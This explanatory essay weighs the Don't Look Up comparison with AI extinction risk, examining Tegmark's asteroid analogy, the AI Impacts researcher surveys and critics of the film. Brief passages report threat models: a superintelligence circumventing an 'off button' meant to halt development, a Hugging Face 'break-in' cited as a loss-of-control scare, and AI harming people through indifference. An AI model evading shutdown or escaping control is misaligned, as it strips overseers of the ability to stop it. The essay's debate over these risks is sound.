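Some people who think governments are ignoring the risk of extinction from AI say they are living in *Don't Look Up*. In the film, the president is focused on winning the midterm elections, and she takes an approaching comet seriously only when she needs a distraction from a scandal.

Adam McKay wrote and directed "Don't Look Up" from a story he devised with the journalist David Sirota. Two astronomers, the doctoral student Kate Dibiasky and her adviser Randall Mindy, discover a comet that will hit the Earth in about six months and wipe out humanity. President Janie Orlean delays acting, then launches a mission to deflect it with nuclear weapons. She abandons the mission when Peter Isherwell, a major donor and billionaire who runs a phone company, finds that the comet contains trillions of dollars' worth of rare metals. His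 company's untested plan to break up the comet and collect the pieces fails, and the comet hits the Earth.

McKay meant the comet to stand for climate change. He and Sirota were complaining about how little the news covered the subject when Sirota said it was as if a comet were coming to destroy everyone and nobody cared. In its second week, people watched the film for 152 million hours, a Netflix record at the time. Only 56% of critics' reviews were favourable, and several called it smug, but it received four Oscar nominations, including best picture. Climate scientists liked it more than the critics did, and one of them, Peter Kalmus, called it the most accurate film he had seen about society's failure to respond to climate breakdown.

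### Softened words in the film

When the astronomers reach the Oval Office, Mindy says the comet is certain to hit. Someone asks whether they can call it a "potentially significant event". Mindy then gives the exact probability, 99.78%. Orlean's son is relieved that it isn't 100%, and Orlean tells everyone to call it 70% and move on.

The film's phrase "potentially significant event" is as vague as Sam Altman's "significant harm". President Orlean does something worse when she changes the comet's probability of impact, because she knows the correct figure. But real officials have no such calculation to falsify for AI. When Rishi Sunak called loss of control unlikely, he was choosing between experts who disagreed.

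The astronomers next go on a cheerful morning television show. One host, Jack Bremmer, asks whether the comet will hit his ex-wife's house in New Jersey and says he needs it to. Dibiasky loses her temper, shouts that everyone is going to die and walks out. This scene most closely resembles a real event, the laughter at Peter Doocy's question in the White House briefing room.

However, the scene gives little support to the idea that plain speaking works. Dibiasky gives the plainest warning in the film, and the public makes fun of her. Mindy stays calm, gets a government job and ends up promoting Isherwell's plan. Jacob Coxon's blunt posts in September 2026 did better than Dibiasky's outburst, since colleagues confirmed what he said and dozens of members of Congress called for action.

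Once Isherwell's plan to mine the comet is public, some people support it because it will create jobs, and Dibiasky's parents tell her they are in favour of those jobs. Jobs are a reason to welcome the comet in the film, whereas in the AI debate people mostly expect to lose them. Both conversations move from death to the economy, but a senator who warns about unemployment is still warning people about a harm from AI. Isherwell's promises more closely resemble the speeches of AI executives who expect their technology to cure diseases and make everyone rich.

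### Max Tegmark's asteroid

*The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) contains one of the fullest versions of the comparison. Max Tegmark is an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which a month earlier had called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. He asks readers to suppose that astronomers have found a large asteroid and that half of them give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Humanity would presumably rush to deflect it. He writes that half of AI researchers say the same about AI, yet the most influential responses have been "denial, mockery, and resignation".

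Tegmark then rewrites 13 common responses to the danger as remarks about the asteroid. They include "It won't hit us for a long time", "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us" and "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first", which is his version of the worry that China will win the race.

Tegmark answers "The asteroid will stop before hitting us" with an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in the 1960s. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. If Good was right, AI would not stay at the human level for long, which is why Tegmark expects superintelligence. To explain why it would kill people, he points to the West African black rhino, which people drove to extinction without hating it, much as Yudkowsky and Soares point to orangutans.

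Under "Don't talk about the asteroid", Tegmark complains that the public hears about jobs and bias instead of superintelligence. He thinks companies fear regulation and researchers fear losing their funding. His example is a statement in which current and former presidents of the largest society of AI researchers listed many risks but left out superintelligence. This is weak evidence of fear, because the presidents may not have believed in the danger. Thomas Dietterich, who once led the society, later pointed out that some AI researchers don't expect anyone to build a machine that outperforms people at everything.

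### Ginis and Sirota bring up jobs

Vincent Ginis used the comparison in the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard* after the Paris summit of February 2025, though he admitted that opinion writers overuse it. According to Ginis, news emerged that same week that Altman had told President Trump that human-level AI could arrive during his term, and Dario Amodei had predicted superintelligence by 2027 at the latest. The governments in Paris argued about who would control AI and who would stay ahead. Ginis thought this was dangerous because countries need to cooperate to deal with the risks, and treating AI as a strategic asset to compete over makes them rivals.

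His own article uses softened wording. He writes that AI safety was once about "risks to humanity", then lists lost jobs, disinformation and AI making decisions beyond human control, in that order. The English version never mentions extinction, although he compares the summit to a film in which everyone is about to die.

David Sirota, a former speechwriter for Bernie Sanders, accepts the parallel in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *I Challenged DON’T LOOK UP’s Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*. He said the warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and others should be "front of mind", and that he feels he is inside his own film when he sees the Trump administration trying to stop states from regulating AI. He put his p(doom) at "way higher than 10%", though he had to ask what the term meant.

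But Sirota spent much of the conversation on other subjects. He considers concentrated wealth and power the central problem in American life. When asked about AI, he began with the factory workers who lost their jobs after the free-trade agreements of the 1990s, and argued that office workers are panicking now because they know how badly the country treated those workers. Shapira asked what the most likely cause would be if humanity had ended by 2100. Sirota chose nuclear war, but added that he might have said AI a few weeks earlier. He supports a moratorium on data centres and told Shapira to "take your pick" of the reasons, from the environment to extinction.

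Sirota answered every question Shapira asked about extinction, so he isn't using jobs as a euphemism for it. He said he wasn't qualified to judge how real the prospect of superintelligence is. For him, the film is about whether a society can focus on what matters, which includes climate change, AI and access to medical care.

Tegmark had earlier been a guest on Lever Time, the podcast Sirota hosted. The episode description says that AI could replace most human labour and mentions "the (small!) probability it becomes the Terminator" only at the end. Tegmark's essay treats a 10% chance of extinction as an emergency.

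### A comet can be measured

An astronomer who finds a comet can photograph it again the next night, and so can anyone else with a good telescope. Gravity determines its path, so each new observation makes the forecast more precise. In February 2025, NASA estimated about a 3% chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032. Astronomers kept measuring its position, and within a week the estimate had dropped to almost zero.

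Nobody has observed a superintelligence. The case for extinction is an argument with several steps, and people who doubt a step can't settle the matter by observation, as they could with a comet. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) objects in its subtitle that imagining something terrible "does not mean it will happen". Near the end of the film, the comet is bright enough for anyone to see, and even Orlean's supporters turn on her. Tegmark and Ginis both finish by telling readers to look up, but people who look at AI interpret the same events differently. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed many people about loss of control, while Philip Ball saw it as a badly supervised experiment.

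Tegmark's version partly answers this objection. The comet in the film is practically certain to hit, but his asteroid has only a 10% chance of killing everyone. Most people would still want to deflect it. Someone who would act on a 10% estimate from astronomers but not on the same estimate from AI researchers needs to explain the difference.

A good explanation is that astronomers calculate their 10% by a method that has predicted the movements of thousands of objects, while an AI researcher's 10% is a personal judgment about something that has never happened. But a poorly supported estimate can also be too low, so a government that doesn't trust the 10% has reason to look for better evidence, but not to assume the risk is zero.

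### Half of AI researchers

Tegmark's figure comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that 48% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on the long-run effect of advanced AI being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Another 25% put the chance at 0%.

"Half" is a fair way to round 48%, but an outcome could be extremely bad without killing everyone. AI Impacts asked 162 of the researchers a more specific question: how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, so at least half gave 10% or more, but this wording also covers a future in which people survive without any power. Tegmark therefore overstated the researchers' claim, rather than softening it, when he wrote that half of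 them give AI a 10% chance of "causing human extinction".

Tegmark's sentence also sets a minimum for the average estimate. Suppose half of researchers say exactly 10% and the other half say 0%:

(½ × 10%) + (½ × 0%) = 5%

A higher answer from anyone in either half would raise the average, so the average must be at least 5%. The real averages were well above this minimum because some researchers gave much higher answers.

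In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

| Outcome | 2022: median, mean | 2023: median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, assuming machines come to outperform people at every task | 5%, 14% | 5%, 9% |
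| Advances in AI cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% |
| Advances in AI cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | Not asked | 5%, 14.4% |

The share of AI researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. On the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51% in 2023. So "half of AI researchers" was still roughly true for one wording of the question, but not for the others.

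Researchers also gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general. That can't be right, because losing control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the researchers as a group made the same mistake as the Americans in YouGov's poll who feared nuclear extinction more than extinction from any cause.

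### How far to trust the surveys

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. If all the others had answered 0%, the average estimate for AI causing extinction or disempowerment would have been about 2.4% instead of 16.2%. That is an extreme assumption, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to reject it. The invitation described the survey only as being about the future of AI progress, and respondents were offered payment, so people had motives for answering other than fear of extinction. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median estimate of 5%.

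The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) found that most groups had responded at similar rates. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, but those who did reply gave higher probabilities, so some of the missing answers might have raised the estimates. AI Impacts is defending its own work here, but if the respondents were mostly worried volunteers, it would be hard to explain why people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median.

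The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. People gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their answers might vary less, but nobody knows what they would have said after seeing those odds.

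They aren't professional forecasters either. In 2023, respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The respondents had greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Their forecast wasn't about danger, but it shows how wrong experts can be about their own field.

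Several researchers objected to the survey itself in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part because some of them required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. He also doubted that many respondents had analysed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that it left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruist organisations, which also pay for campaigns about existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that at least one survey should ask researchers whether they consider extinction a concern.

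For a rival survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), University College London questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Only 3% named an existential threat as their greatest worry, and Responsible AI UK argued from this, in an article about the survey, that AI researchers are not much concerned about such a threat. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about criminals using AI, which is already happening. AI Impacts says that just 4% of those invited to take the University College London survey replied.

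AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for researchers' views. It put the same question to 241 AI models, whose answers aren't an independent opinion because the models learned from what people have written.

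Finally, unlike Tegmark's astronomers, AI researchers don't study extinction for a living. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why estimates of the risk range from practically zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had come across few of the basic ideas in AI safety. This could mean that their low estimates are uninformed, or that people who study safety have talked each other into high ones.

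The surveys are good evidence against the claim that only cranks and company executives worry about extinction. They don't measure the chance of extinction, so a critic who accepts every figure can still reject the comparison with an asteroid.

### Who profits and who gives the warning

Unlike AI, a comet has no manufacturer or customers, but the film gives it commercial value. Isherwell values its metals at almost $140 trillion, and Mindy asks what trillions of dollars matter if everyone dies. Shapira showed Sirota a video that cuts between such scenes and real speeches, including one in which a computer scientist estimates that human-level AI is worth at least $15 quadrillion.

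But AI is already useful, while the comet's riches are only a promise. Shapira, who wants an international treaty to control AI, admits that this makes AI a harder problem than climate change. Solar and wind power can replace fossil fuels, but he sees nothing that can replace AI. He no longer writes code himself because AI does it. Tegmark replies that superintelligence will bring its benefits only if it shares human aims. The pause he supported applied to models more powerful than GPT-4, so people would have kept the tools they had.

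The people giving the warning are also different. In the film, university astronomers give it and the billionaire tells everyone not to worry. With AI, the heads of three leading companies signed a statement about extinction, and Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". This makes the warning harder to dismiss as the work of outsiders, but it also raises the question of why the companies keep building their most advanced models when they could stop immediately. Dibiasky never has to answer such a question because the astronomers have no control over the comet.

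Tegmark believes company leaders have good intentions, but says that competition makes it hard for them to slow down and that "no player can pause alone". If so, the comparison would fit better if the film had several Isherwells, each pulling the comet closer because the others were doing the same. Orlean could have saved everyone by letting one mission continue, whereas a president who wanted to stop superintelligence would need agreements with rival companies and with China.

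### When the danger would be over

Deflecting a comet is difficult, but everyone knows what would count as success. The comet would miss Earth on a known date, and people could stop worrying. The film's scientists give their mission an 81% chance of working. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, and astronomers measured that its orbit had shortened by about half an hour.

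There are two very different ways to avoid the danger from AI. Researchers could learn to make superintelligence reliably share human aims, but Tegmark says his field has failed to develop a trustworthy plan for this. Alternatively, companies and governments could agree not to build it. That is easier to describe, but the agreement would have to last indefinitely, because every year somebody could start again with cheaper computers.

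Shapira's answer is to build an "off button" first, a treaty with an agreed way to halt AI development if things go wrong. Sirota compared this to the hotline Washington and Moscow set up to prevent an accidental nuclear war. He was confident that somebody knows how to build such a button, though he acknowledged the objection that a superintelligence might find a way around it.

These differences would also count against comparing the comet to climate change, the film's original subject. Fossil fuels have producers and customers, and no single mission can stop climate change or show on a given day that the danger has passed. The astronomer Rebecca Oppenheimer questioned whether a comet could represent something so slow. Yet many climate scientists found the film true to their experience because they recognised the indifference it shows. On these points, the comet may fit AI about as well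 as it fits climate change. It fits AI much worse on evidence, since thermometers have recorded global warming for decades.

### Whom the film tells people to trust

In Astral Codex Ten's *Movie Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the film can't teach people who are unable to judge the science themselves whom to believe. Many viewers took its message to be "believe experts", but in the story the head of NASA says there is nothing to worry about, Nobel laureates endorse Isherwell's plan, and Mindy appears in commercials to reassure the public. The one scientist who keeps telling the truth ends up bagging groceries. Alexander writes that the moral, taken seriously, would be that "all conspiracy theories are true". Someone who applied it to COVID-19 would refuse the vaccine, because official scientists recommend it and a company profits from it.

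He thinks the film mixes two stories that its makers like. In one, a brave outsider exposes a lying establishment, and in the other, educated people resist ignorant cranks. Both are presented as pro-science, but they have opposite implications for whom to trust.

Wright (2022), in *Don't Look Down! (A review of Don't Look Up)*, suggests more simply that McKay meant what he showed. The film mocks Orlean's working-class supporters, but also scientists, newspaper editors, television hosts, a billionaire and celebrities who give money to manatee sanctuaries. Wright reads the message as being that elites deserve much of the public's suspicion and that nearly everyone is part of the problem. He notes that McKay supports Bernie Sanders, who distrusts elites more than most Democrats do.

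Wright's reading fits the plot better, but it doesn't answer Alexander's practical question of how viewers can tell which experts are lying and which outsiders are right. For AI, they would have to choose between prize-winning scientists who disagree about whether to fear extinction. Coxon could be Dibiasky, since he left a powerful organisation to warn everyone. But the film equally supports a critic who thinks AI companies profit from fear and casts them as Isherwell, a businessman who exaggerates what he controls and calls on famous scientists to back him up.

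### Whether the comparison can be answered

According to Alexander, the one claim the film never contradicts is that "this is an easy question". When Orlean's supporters chant "Don't look up" at a rally, the comet is visible above their heads. Viewers can tell that the supporters are wrong without knowing any astronomy, and can enjoy feeling cleverer than them. The critic Katherine Cross similarly complained that the film flatters liberal viewers into thinking they are the last sane people in a world of morons.

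Anyone who compares AI to the comet risks bringing that attitude along. In Tegmark's headings, for example, a computer scientist's doubt that superintelligence is possible becomes "There is no asteroid", and the view that it is decades away becomes "It won't hit us for a long time". Once AI is described as an asteroid, every reply sounds like denial. The comparison would sound just as convincing if the danger were imaginary, because people who are wrong about a catastrophe also feel like ignored scientists.

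In Tegmark's defence, he gives reasons under most of his headings, and a critic can dispute them without accepting the asteroid comparison. His opening example depends on a number, so a critic can question the survey behind it, or accept that the chance is 10% and argue that a pause would do little to reduce it. But someone who says only "we're living in *Don't Look Up*" claims that the danger is real and obvious without giving evidence.

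People can make the comparison without insulting those who disagree. Ginis concedes that scientists are divided over AI and says this lets politicians pick whichever account suits them. Alexander ends his review by saying he believes a metaphorical comet is on its way and that a technology executive is wrongly telling people not to worry. He expects half his readers to disagree, and doesn't think the film will help settle the disagreement.

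### What the film did to its audience

None of these writers cites a measurement of whether the film changed what viewers believed or did. The published figures only count viewing. About 10 million American households had watched the film by March 2022, but people who watch a satire about ignored scientists may already agree with the scientists. Tegmark says that many of his colleagues called it their favourite film ever because it gave them comic relief after years of exasperation. That helped people who were already worried, but it doesn't show that the film made anyone else worried.

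Sirota himself told Shapira that it is now hard to imagine any film shaking the public into political awareness, though "we certainly tried". He gave *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war, as an example of one that succeeded. That film had an advantage that *Don't Look Up* lacked, because it frightened President Reagan. Sirota credits it with new laws on computer security, but the one he named, the Computer Security Act, didn't pass until 1987, so the film can't have been the only cause.
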